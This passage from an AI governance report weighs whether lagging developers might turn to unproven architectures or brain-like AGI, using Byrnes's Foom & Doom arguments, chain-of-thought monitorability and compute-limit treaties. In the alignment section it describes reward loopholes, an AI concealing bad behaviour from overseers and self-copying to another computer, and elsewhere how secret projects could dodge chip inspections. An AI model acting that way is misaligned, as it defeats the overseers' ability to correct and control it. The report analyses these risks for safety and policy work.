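If these numbers are roughly right, a Mamba-style model that writes out its reasoning would be only slightly riskier than a transformer, even if no interpretability tool worked on it. A latent-reasoning model would be several times riskier. The Mamba result depends on interpretability tools being weak. If they caught 80% of flaws, losing them would raise the share that gets through from 2% to 10%. The checks also probably aren't independent, since a model that is good at hiding something may evade all of them at once.

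Ordinary models may be heading toward what the table's last row describes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI link this ability to better pretraining in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned developers against racing to build models that nobody can monitor.

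This trend makes unproven architectures look less dangerous, but only because the alternative is getting worse. In the table, a latent-reasoning model with no interpretability tools lets through about six times as many flaws as today's transformer, but only about twice as many as the weakened transformer. Developers might be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that made written reasoning more informative in three kinds of model where it had deteriorated. A developer could try this with a new architecture too, as long as the model still writes something.

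An architecture can also be hazardous simply because its developer knows less about how it fails. A small company building a transformer can read years of reports on jailbreaks, invented facts and cheating on tests. Many of these problems come from the training data or the reward rather than the architecture, and much of that experience should therefore carry over to Mamba or to a diffusion model. It is less useful for a system that learns entirely from its own actions.

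### How long the tools take to arrive

The first transformer was published in 2017, and researchers took until 2024 to develop sparse autoencoders that worked on models with billions of parameters. Tools for newer architectures have taken less time because researchers could adapt existing ones.

| Model | Published | Study | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | December 2023 | Paulo and colleagues, April 2024 | 4 months |
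| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | June 2025 | Ren and Liu, January 2026 | 7 months |
| LLaDA-8B | February 2025 | *DLM-Scope*, February 2026 | 12 months |
| Ouro | October 2025 | Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026 | 12 months |
| SpikingBrain | September 2025 | Apparently none | At least 15 months |

These delays may be overestimates, because other teams may have published something earlier. They also leave out the long work of turning a first study on a small model into a tool that a company could rely on. Researchers have studied Mamba for nearly three years, and basic questions about its state are still open.

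A developer trying to overtake the leader could lose most or all of its lead if it waited four to twelve months for outsiders to build tools, because the leader would probably need between three months and a year to copy its new method. Few developers would wait voluntarily.

A developer could build the tools itself. The sparse autoencoders for diffusion models had about 16,000 features each and ran on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which a small company could easily afford. It would be harder to find people who know how to do this and to persuade them that their results could delay a release.

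Outside researchers could study nearly all the models in the table because the developers published the weights. A startup that kept its weights private would not get this free help, and a secret project under a ban couldn't even describe its architecture to an outside expert.

Converting an existing open model, as in SpikingBrain, would make a new architecture easier to check. The developer could ask the original and converted models the same questions and examine the cases where their answers differed. Conversion would also save most of the pretraining compute. But the converted model may keep most of the original's limits, so conversion is more useful for saving compute than for overtaking the leader.

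## The case that a small team could build superintelligence with little compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a more radical change than new kinds of language model, which still learn mainly by imitating what people have written. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a small group with a few chips could turn an obscure research project into superintelligence within about two years. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. "Foom" is slang for a sudden jump to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that such an AI would be indifferent to whether people live or die unless someone first invents a way to prevent this.

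Byrnes makes the fullest case that an unproven paradigm could be both feasible for a far-behind developer and much worse than copying the leader. He argues for some of the steps and states the others as beliefs.

### From the brain to a gaming graphics card

Byrnes starts with the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar wiring. He thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from scratch. Nobody knows how it works, but people use it to see, talk, do science and run companies. The plan for the whole brain also has to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People later invented farming, computers and rockets with brains built to that same plan. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers could find.

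His evidence for this step is real but weaker than he needs. The brain shows that a general learning algorithm exists, but that doesn't mean anyone will find it soon. One commenter points out that the genome has plenty of room for 20 separate innovations, each of which could be hard to work out.

Byrnes calls the AI he expects "brain-like AGI", meaning AI that uses the same algorithmic tricks as the brain. He doesn't mean spiking networks, evolutionary search or a digital copy of someone's brain, so the success or failure of a model like SpikingBrain has little bearing on his argument.

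Byrnes then states his belief that language models lack this core and will never become superintelligent, whatever data, training or tools developers add. He says he won't argue for it.

He also declines to defend his compute estimate, but refers readers to an earlier post. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. More cautiously, he expects training to take at most a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²², which ten H100s at full speed could perform in about 23 days. A saving that large would easily make up for a tenfold compute gap.

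Other estimates based on the human brain are much higher. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell estimates the brain's computation over 32 years, adjusts for the slow memory of today's chips, and arrives at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. That is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's upper figure, and would take ten H100s between three and 300 years.

But a far-behind developer could afford the training run even if Cannell is right. According to one comment on Byrnes's post, 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that price, a training run in Cannell's range would cost between $700,000 and $67 million, and several startups with unproven methods have raised far more. A cost of $67 million per run would mostly hinder the search for the algorithm, since few developers can afford hundreds of failed experiments at that price.

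### From the first impressive result to superintelligence

Byrnes thinks researchers would need about 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years in two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the same progress with language models takes millions of person-years of research, mostly done by AI.

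The count excludes the work of building a brain-like system that does anything language models can't, which Byrnes grants will be substantial. He guesses that superintelligence is 5 to 25 years away, and he expects the research to look like an obscure academic specialty until shortly before it arrives.

He gives several reasons for expecting the last stretch to be short:

- Language models reach human level by copying people, so it is unclear how they would go much further. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, and whatever got it to human level should take it past.
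- Once developers had a human-level system, they could make it larger and faster, run many copies and let the copies share what they learned.
- Neuroscientists have written perhaps 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. Someone who understood the basic design could use them to fill in whatever was missing.
- Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck that would let a system do impressive work but hold it below superintelligence for hundreds of person-years.

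Byrnes does argue for this step, though largely by analogy. The main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and needed little extra work to get from skilled to superhuman. Cannell objects that AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, and that Go is an extremely simple world. AlphaZero is therefore poor evidence that a system could learn about the real world on one graphics card. The lack of an obvious bottleneck is also weak evidence, because nobody has built such a system and seen where it gets stuck.

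### Why Byrnes expects it to be harder to align

Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly nice because they get nearly all their abilities from imitation. During pretraining, a model picks up human habits and manners along with skills. Later training mostly selects among behaviors the model has already learned.

Byrnes credits imitation with 99% of a language model's competence. He illustrates this with invented odds that a model will find a hard mathematical proof. The chance is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human feedback and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and all later training multiplies it by only 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement in this example, which is less than 99% but still most of it.

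Brain-like AGI would instead predict the results of possible plans, score them using what had earned rewards in the past, and carry out the best one. If it saw a man waiting in line for ice cream, it would learn that people who wait in line get ice cream, but it wouldn't start to care about waiting its turn. Byrnes thinks most people care about such things because evolution built social instincts into the brain's reward system. An AI without these instincts would treat people as tools or obstacles and be kind only when kindness was useful.

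Programmers could try to reward kindness, but Byrnes expects several problems:

- **Loopholes.** The AI would learn from the reward function as written, not as its programmers meant it. One game-playing program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.
- **Concealment.** Programmers can punish only the bad behavior they notice, so the AI may learn to avoid getting caught.
- **Irreversible mistakes.** The AI would judge a new plan by its own estimate of the reward. If it wrongly expected a high reward for copying itself to another computer, correcting it afterward would be too late.
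- **Constant change.** The system would keep learning as it worked, so developers couldn't rely on tests from months earlier.
- **Weak supervisors.** Suppose the AI had spent six months learning to run a company. A less capable AI couldn't judge one of its decisions without learning much of the same material, and that might change the supervisor's goals too.

Byrnes argues for the danger in much more detail than for the low compute requirement. His argument for the danger would still apply if a system of this kind needed a huge data center, but it does depend on the system learning little or nothing by imitation. Ineffable Intelligence comes closer to this than any other company discussed so far, but it wants a lot of compute, so it might build a system that has the dangers Byrnes describes but needs more compute than he predicts.

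He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Human brains also learn from rewards, yet most people aren't ruthless, so a reward function that produces kindness must be possible. He guesses that the human reward function would fill only dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what they are. When an interviewer asked him in February 2026 for his probability of doom, he reluctantly said 90%.

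### Why hasn't anyone found it?

Byrnes argues that a far better kind of AI could be possible even though no one has found it yet. He associates the opposing view, that someone should have found it by now because it would be worth so much, with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects progress to be fairly smooth. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there are large profits to be made, but lists exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still unproved despite a $1 million prize.

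Suitcases are a weak example of how long a valuable discovery can take, because hardly anyone was trying to reinvent them, while thousands of people are trying to improve AI. The Riemann hypothesis is a better example, because mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years before AI helped prove it in November 2026. But the proof makes it easier to imagine AI discovering the next paradigm.

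Researchers might also have found much of the algorithm already without recognizing it. One commenter quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge as writing that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that Mamba, RWKV and several other designs match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests they all face the same limit. Another replies that the limit could come from the general approach these designs share. Nobody can settle this disagreement without knowing how the cortex works.

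### Will language models get there first?

If language models become superintelligent before anyone understands the brain, a brain-like paradigm will hardly matter. Byrnes answers only that he doesn't expect this to happen and that everyone will find out fairly soon.

Language models might instead discover the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only in the way that other research tools do, such as Google or a programming library. This reply looks weaker than it did in 2025 because AI now does a substantial share of the work at leading labs, though METR's study of Anthropic suggests that it can't yet do the most important parts alone.

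Byrnes adds that he may not care who makes the discovery, because he wants to prepare for what comes after it. That is reasonable for a safety researcher. But who makes the discovery matters a great deal to a far-behind developer, because the leader can run the most AI researchers and would probably make it first.

### The argument for a slower takeoff

The most detailed objection is a comment by Ryan Greenblatt. He accepts that a new paradigm is possible, but expects a weak and inefficient version to come first. Developers would run it on large clusters and perhaps combine it with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with far more compute would have a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

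Greenblatt doubts that a simple core leads to quick progress. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to today's systems took years of research. He also thinks the brain looks more complicated than a language model. Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and he estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman performance takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

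Byrnes replies that weak versions will exist but won't impress anyone, because language models will already do better at anything a system missing an essential part can do. He is also skeptical about combining the two approaches. A person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and he thinks she would learn more slowly if a module made her repeat it instead. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from one another, whatever Byrnes calls it, and that developers would find some way to use human data because it gets results sooner.

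Another commenter argues that evolution improves things in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm was probably useful when it appeared, and partial copies should be useful too. Someone else points out that this may not hold for engineers. People developed the steam engine in working stages, but a person copying a finished one piece by piece might have nothing that runs until they add the last piece.

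Byrnes returned to the dispute in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Greenblatt's slow transition is likely if researchers take years to make a new kind of AI efficient, but a sudden jump is more plausible if they get close to the limit of efficiency quickly. Drawing largely on the study by Gundlach and colleagues, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He takes this as support for a sudden jump, but calls it fairly weak evidence and says he is not an expert on training language models.

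Byrnes's estimate leaves out better data and treats reinforcement learning as a separate kind of progress. A commenter on the first version of his post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objects that a small model with modern training can match a much larger one without it, and that this is a gain in efficiency by any normal definition. The transformer is also an awkward precedent for Byrnes, because its advantage grew with compute. He replies that brain-like AGI would need neither huge datasets nor much compute. That reply depends on his estimate of how much compute brain-like AGI would need, which he doesn't defend in these posts.

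Greenblatt puts the chance of the basement scenario at about 3%. In this scenario, a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other developers aren't holding back, for instance because of regulation. It covers only an extreme version of Byrnes's view, since Byrnes allows up to two years for that transition. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress. He thinks this possibility gets too little attention, but any developer, including the leader, could make such an advance.

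### How the argument has held up

Language models have improved a lot since June 2025, and Byrnes has adjusted some of his claims. In the February 2026 interview, he said he no longer predicts that language models will "plateau", because even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He had never made a firm forecast, but conceded that he would probably have been surprised by how much the models could do. He still expected them to struggle more the further they got from their training data.

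That expectation, read broadly, has done badly in mathematics. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that by the start of the year, shock at AI's abilities had given way to something closer to wonder. In August, Willison (2026) described how an internal OpenAI model had solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced in at least a decade. OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000, but didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed three months later.

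In the interview, Byrnes also made a narrower claim that these results don't refute. He accepted that a language model might invent an important new mathematical concept, but he doubted that it could work with the concept for months, build others on top of it and continue indefinitely while its weights stayed the same. As a thought experiment, he imagined millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new data. He doesn't think they would invent science and technology from scratch the way people did.

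Real developers don't have to seal the box, and can train each model on the previous model's discoveries. Byrnes thinks this would work only if something reliably separated good ideas from bad ones, since otherwise the models would learn their own mistakes and get worse. Selecting ideas by their results could solve that problem, but he expects it to make the models more ruthless over time. So even if he is wrong about the limits of language models, he still has an argument that they will become dangerous. He hasn't given up his original claim, and titled his July 2026 post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*.

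The rest of the argument remains almost untested. No small team has built brain-like AGI, but this is hardly evidence against Byrnes, who didn't expect one to by now and predicts few warning signs. There is also no positive evidence yet for the claims about the gaming card or the 30 person-years. However, Greenblatt counts the enormous investment in AI as modest evidence for gradual progress, because people who expected a sudden jump from a small group generally didn't predict that investment.

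### Who would find the algorithm

Byrnes's argument gives developers no advantage for being behind. If compute hardly matters, the leader's researchers can look for the algorithm too, and so can university students. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known, so he expects rules aimed at large data centers to have little effect.

A far-behind developer might still have an advantage if the leader overlooked research on brain-like AGI. In the interview, Byrnes compared language models to airplanes and brain-like AGI to a rocket. Inventing part of a rocket engine doesn't improve any airplane, so people who build airplanes may ignore it. Brain-like AGI fits the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues better than most AI research does, because the leader's data and experience with language models would be worth less. But a leader can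 pay a small team to study the brain at almost no cost to its main business.

Suppose 1,000 researchers are looking for the algorithm and all are equally likely to find it. A startup with ten of them has a 1% chance of being first, and a leader with 100 has a 10% chance. AI systems that do research would widen that gap. If someone published the method, the leader could also run the most copies of the finished system. To overtake the leader, a small team would have to find the algorithm first, keep it secret and use the system before anyone caught up. Byrnes thinks the first superintelligence might be able to prevent rivals, in which case a short lead would be enough.

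Yet a developer that accepted Byrnes's whole argument would have little reason to pursue brain-like AGI. In the earlier example, overtaking the leader was worth 100 and copying was worth 10. Suppose success had a 90% chance of causing a disaster, which would make it worth −100 to the developer instead of 100. Success would then be worth −80 on average, and the switch would not be justified however likely success was. The developers most likely to pursue brain-like AGI are therefore those who believe Byrnes about how easy it would be to build but not about how dangerous it would be.

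## What compute limits and research bans do to the choice of method

The kind of law meant to stop a dangerous AI project affects which methods developers try. Many proposals target compute first, because large data centers are much easier to find than small teams. A cap on large training runs makes the standard paradigm illegal or easy to detect, while methods that need little compute remain hard to detect. The cap therefore gives anyone who wants to get around it a new reason to look for such a method (the substitution effect).

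### How a ban changes the odds

In the earlier example, second place was worth a tenth of first, so a developer needed a 10% chance of overtaking to justify a switch. Suppose second place is worth 10, and that under a ban, a secret project that copies the leader's large training runs has a 90% chance of getting caught, an outcome worth −20. Copying is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17, so the project would do better to give up, which is worth 0.

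A project that uses only a few chips might have a 20% chance of getting caught, so it loses 4 on average if it fails. If success is still worth 100, trying the unproven method beats giving up when the chance of success is above 4/104, or about 4%. The ban has therefore made it worthwhile to try methods that are less likely to succeed. If inspectors could catch half of all small projects, the threshold would go back up to about 9%.

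A ban that works also stops the leading developer from advancing. A secret project would then not have to keep ahead of a rival whose compute quadruples every year, and no lawful developer could copy its method within months.

US export controls on chips are the closest thing to a real test of whether compute limits push developers toward unproven paradigms, and there is little evidence that they have. Most Chinese developers have responded by making language models more efficient and training on American models' outputs. But a strict research ban would rule out both of those options, which export controls leave open.

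### The 2025 treaty proposal

The main proposal that tries to cover new methods comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Its main limits on compute are:

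- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took.
- No one may add more than 10²³ operations of training to a model that existed before the treaty.
- Any run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Owners must declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and let inspectors monitor it.

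Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴, so breaking that limit with a cluster too small to declare would be slow. The limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models looks weaker, because the same chips would reach it in 73 days and a secret project could start from an existing open-weight model.

The more chips a project can hide, the less compute a new method would have to save. The table compares a year of hidden training with a run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of today's largest runs, though some may be bigger. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed and their guesses about detection.

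| Hidden H100s | Could governments find them? | Operations in a year | Gain needed to match 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Owners needn't declare them | 5 × 10²³ | 200 |
| 100 | Quite difficult | 3 × 10²⁴ | 32 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| 10,000 | Probably | 3 × 10²⁶ | None |

A government that hid 10,000 chips could repeat the standard method. With 1,000, it would need a fairly ordinary improvement in efficiency, and it would also need chips for experiments, which the table leaves out. So the treaty pushes secret projects toward radical methods only if inspectors are good at finding chips, because only then would the remaining projects need enormous reductions in compute.

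### Why the treaty also restricts research

Limits on compute alone would soon become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year. After five years at that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹, or three days on 16 H100s. They also worry about sudden advances like the transformer, and about paradigms other than deep learning, which they expect to need far less compute. Without limits on research, they write, "the agreement would not be robust to their success".

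The treaty would restrict research that brings superintelligence materially closer or makes violations harder to detect. This includes better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to allow under supervision and which to prohibit. Countries would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

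American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where former AI researchers work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but the treaty's council, at first just the United States and China, would have to agree to each of these inspections. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory.

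### How far it covers new methods

Scher and colleagues note that a treaty against machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop paradigms outside its definitions, so they define AI broadly. Even so, their draft treaty covers some of the routes in this report much better than others.

**Evolutionary search** counts as training if it adjusts a network's parameters, because the definition of training includes "other search/learning methods". A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites only the code around a model, doesn't count, so the technical body would have to use the research rules to restrict it.

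**Self-improvement loops and unsupervised agents** rely heavily on running existing models, while the draft treaty focuses on training. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this judgment is out of date, so a treaty signed now would also need to monitor what models are doing. Scher and colleagues expect such monitoring to be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

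The limit on undeclared chips would still help somewhat. A model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, more than the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s have. But a secret project could use a smaller model.

Unfamiliar architectures would need approval for any run above 10²² operations. Smaller runs would be subject only to the research rules. Byrnes's cautious estimate for brain-like AGI, about 2 × 10²² operations, is just above that threshold, but 16 undeclared H100s could perform that many operations in 15 days.

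The technical body could also restrict whole paradigms, including brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and older AI that follows hand-written rules, but it would do so only if research in one of them seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. If Byrnes is right that the decisive paradigm will look unimportant until less than two years before superintelligence, the restriction may come too late. Once someone recognized an emergency, the body's director could change the rules immediately for 30 days.

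Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but concede that work on an alternative paradigm "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware".

### What thresholds miss

Existing laws are much weaker than the treaty and easier to avoid. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If a new method had a compute-equivalent gain of 100, a developer could match a run of 10²⁶ operations with 10²⁴ and stay below both thresholds.

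Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that compute limits rely on the assumption that powerful AI will always need large, visible clusters. That assumption could fail if models get smaller, if developers spread training over many sites, or if people improve open-weight models after their release. Kembery proposes focusing more on who has access to algorithms and data, but acknowledges that this raises harder ethical questions than counting chips.

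Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, makes a similar argument about reasoning models, which gain much of their ability after pretraining. The European Commission can classify a model as risky based on its capabilities as well as its compute. But Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more than the law implies, because officials need some way to decide which models to examine. The paper proposes more transparency, along with monitoring of data, algorithms and the compute used to run models.

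Caputo relied partly on reports that pretraining was running out of room to improve, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that pretraining loss has kept falling at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument about thresholds has held up better. In November 2026, Pachocki suggested that labs agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. In the same paper, which is Anthropic's response, Kaplan warns that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

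凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to the idea of an AI speed limit, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on how low a model's loss could go would have stopped the weaker model first.

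Kaplan also predicts that if a limit covered only pretraining, the leading companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. This shift would stay within the standard paradigm, but a limit could still push developers toward a more dangerous method even when nobody is hiding anything.

A limit on loss could catch a language model trained by a much more efficient method, which a limit on compute would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Neither limit would work well for a system that doesn't predict text.

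### Can anyone police small experiments?

Byrnes thinks the next paradigm will come from researchers who play with toy models and publish the results openly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls regulation of this activity so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. Governments can keep nuclear secrets out of public archives, but he finds it hard to imagine them doing the same with papers on toy models.

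He points out that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, probably encryption, and that the restrictions didn't stop it from spreading before a court found them unconstitutional. Scher and colleagues cite US export controls on encryption as a precedent for restricting research, even though those controls apparently failed.

Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models help competing paradigms. Researchers working on new paradigms can agree that language models are dangerous and present their own work as safer, using labels such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks most of them are sincere, which would make it harder for regulators to see the problem. The treaty's exception for specific applications could cause similar confusion, since early work on a general learning algorithm might look like robotics.

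The best reply is that small experiments usually aren't enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) accepts that governments can't detect every cluster big enough for the small experiments Barnett studied. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth pursuing. If inspectors also review the methods used on monitored clusters, a secret project can't test its discoveries there without revealing them.

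This reply works well for neural network improvements that depend on scale, but poorly if Byrnes is right about compute, because a project could then run both its small experiments and its final training on hidden chips.

A research ban would also cut off new supplies of the papers, experienced staff and open-weight models that a secret project depends on. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

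If that guess is right, a broad ban could reduce the number of researchers who work on unproven paradigms but increase their share of all researchers. The table starts with 100 researchers and uses invented numbers for how many switch.

| Rule | On the standard paradigm | On unproven paradigms |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 95 | 5 |
| A ban on large training runs only, and a fifth of those affected switch | 76 | 24 |
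| A research ban that leaves 10 researchers, half on unproven paradigms | 5 | 5 |
| A research ban that leaves one researcher, on an unproven paradigm | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the most worrying, because those researchers can work openly, publish and learn from one another. A compute cap alone could speed up the search for new paradigms, while a cap combined with a well-enforced research ban would probably slow it. But the few people who kept working despite the ban would be harder to monitor and probably less cautious than average.

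AI could make these numbers less relevant. Scher notes that if models can do most AI research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any people, so interviews and whistleblowers become less useful. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem and is unsure whether countries could verify a research ban at all.

### Watching and preparing instead

Governments could also monitor alternative research programs without banning them. The CSET report by Hannas and colleagues on Chinese critics of language models is a small example, based on public sources. Monitoring costs little and needs no treaty. It works best when researchers want an audience, as most academics and startups do, but it would probably miss a secret project.

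*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) observes that countries can see one another's AI projects today partly because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. If new methods needed few chips, a country might no longer know whether its rival was close to a breakthrough, and it would find it harder to deter that rival by threatening sabotage.

Another option is to fund safety research on unproven paradigms before any of them works. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that this has to happen while a paradigm still looks irrelevant, because there will be little time afterward. He wants researchers to develop alignment methods and ways to test a system in isolation. For brain-like AGI, they can start by studying existing brains.

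Such research could help people build the thing it is supposed to make safe. For example, while studying why the Hierarchical Reasoning Model fails, Ren and Liu also found a way to make it better at Sudoku. Byrnes himself complains that some work presented as safety research is an attempt to invent the next paradigm.

Suppose safety research makes a dangerous system safer by a fraction s, but makes it more likely that someone builds one by a fraction a. Expected harm falls if

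(1 + a)(1 − s) < 1.

If the research cuts the danger by 20%, it is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by less than 25%. A few safety researchers probably won't speed up a large field that much, but adding ten to an obscure field with a dozen researchers could speed it up a lot, especially if they figure out how the learning algorithm itself works.

This is a reason to be selective about which safety research to fund. Research on isolated testing, or on how to choose rewards that don't produce ruthless behavior, can proceed without a more capable system. Research on why a new architecture learns so efficiently is riskier, and some of it may be better left unpublished. But keeping safety methods secret also has a drawback, because a hidden project could download and use them without revealing itself if they were published.

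## More dangerous, or only less likely to succeed

An unproven paradigm could be more dangerous than copying when it works and still carry less risk overall, because it works less often. Let s be the chance that a developer's method produces a system capable of causing a catastrophe, and q the chance that such a system then causes one. Switching is worse than copying only if

s(new) × q(new) > s(copy) × q(copy).

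Since q can't exceed 1, switching can't be worse when s(new)/s(copy) is below q(copy). The table uses invented numbers.

| Method | s | q | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the leader | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Unproven paradigm | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Unproven paradigm with better odds | 5% | 60% | 3% |

If switching to an unproven method has a 2% chance of success, it is at most as risky as copying the leading developers, even if success would make a catastrophe certain. If the chance is 5%, switching is 50% riskier than copying. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance for a method that hasn't worked yet.

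Few developers choose between copying and a full switch. Suppose a developer keeps copying, with its s falling slightly to 19.5%, and also runs a small side project with a 0.5% chance of success. Its total risk is about 2.2%, so the side project adds risk even though a full switch would reduce it.

Startups like AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence never copied the leader, and they might not exist without their unproven methods. Most of the risk they create is probably additional, because the right comparison is with a world where they don't exist rather than one where they copy the leader.

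### Twenty attempts instead of one

A small risk adds up when many developers take it. If 20 developers each have an independent 1.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.988²⁰, or about 21%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Developers read the same papers, start from the same open models and have similar ideas about what might work, so they may all fail for the same reason. Suppose a paradigm has a 10% chance of being workable at all on little compute, and each developer has a 20% chance of success if it is. Each developer still has a 2% chance of success, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 9%. If we also assume that either every success with the paradigm would be catastrophic or none would, it falls further, to about 6%.

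Copiers are probably even more alike. If twenty copiers each had an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 33%. If they either all inherited the same dangerous flaw from the leader or all avoided it, the chance would be about 10%.

Correlation also means that if one developer gets an unproven method to work, several others are probably close behind, so stopping the first may only delay the danger.

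### Dangerous without being the best

A developer can be dangerous without overtaking the leader. A system that could help someone make a biological weapon would be a threat even if the leader's system were more capable. A developer needs more than a tenfold compute-equivalent gain to pass a leader with ten times its compute. But if the leader's compute has quadrupled in the past year, the developer needs only a 2.5-fold gain to match what the leader could do a year ago.

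Cheaper training makes an unproven paradigm more likely to produce something dangerous, but it helps copying even more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines how capabilities spread as training costs fall. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders reach each new capability first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. By then the biggest spenders have usually moved on to something better.

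A copier can therefore reach last year's dangerous capability largely by waiting. If waiting raises its chance of success, s, from 20% to 80%, its risk rises to 8%. An unproven paradigm with a q of 60% would then be riskier only if its chance of success were above about 13%.

Some dangerous systems may need little compute and no new paradigm. Pilz and colleagues point out that the first version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took. They worry that specialized biology models could help people develop weapons.

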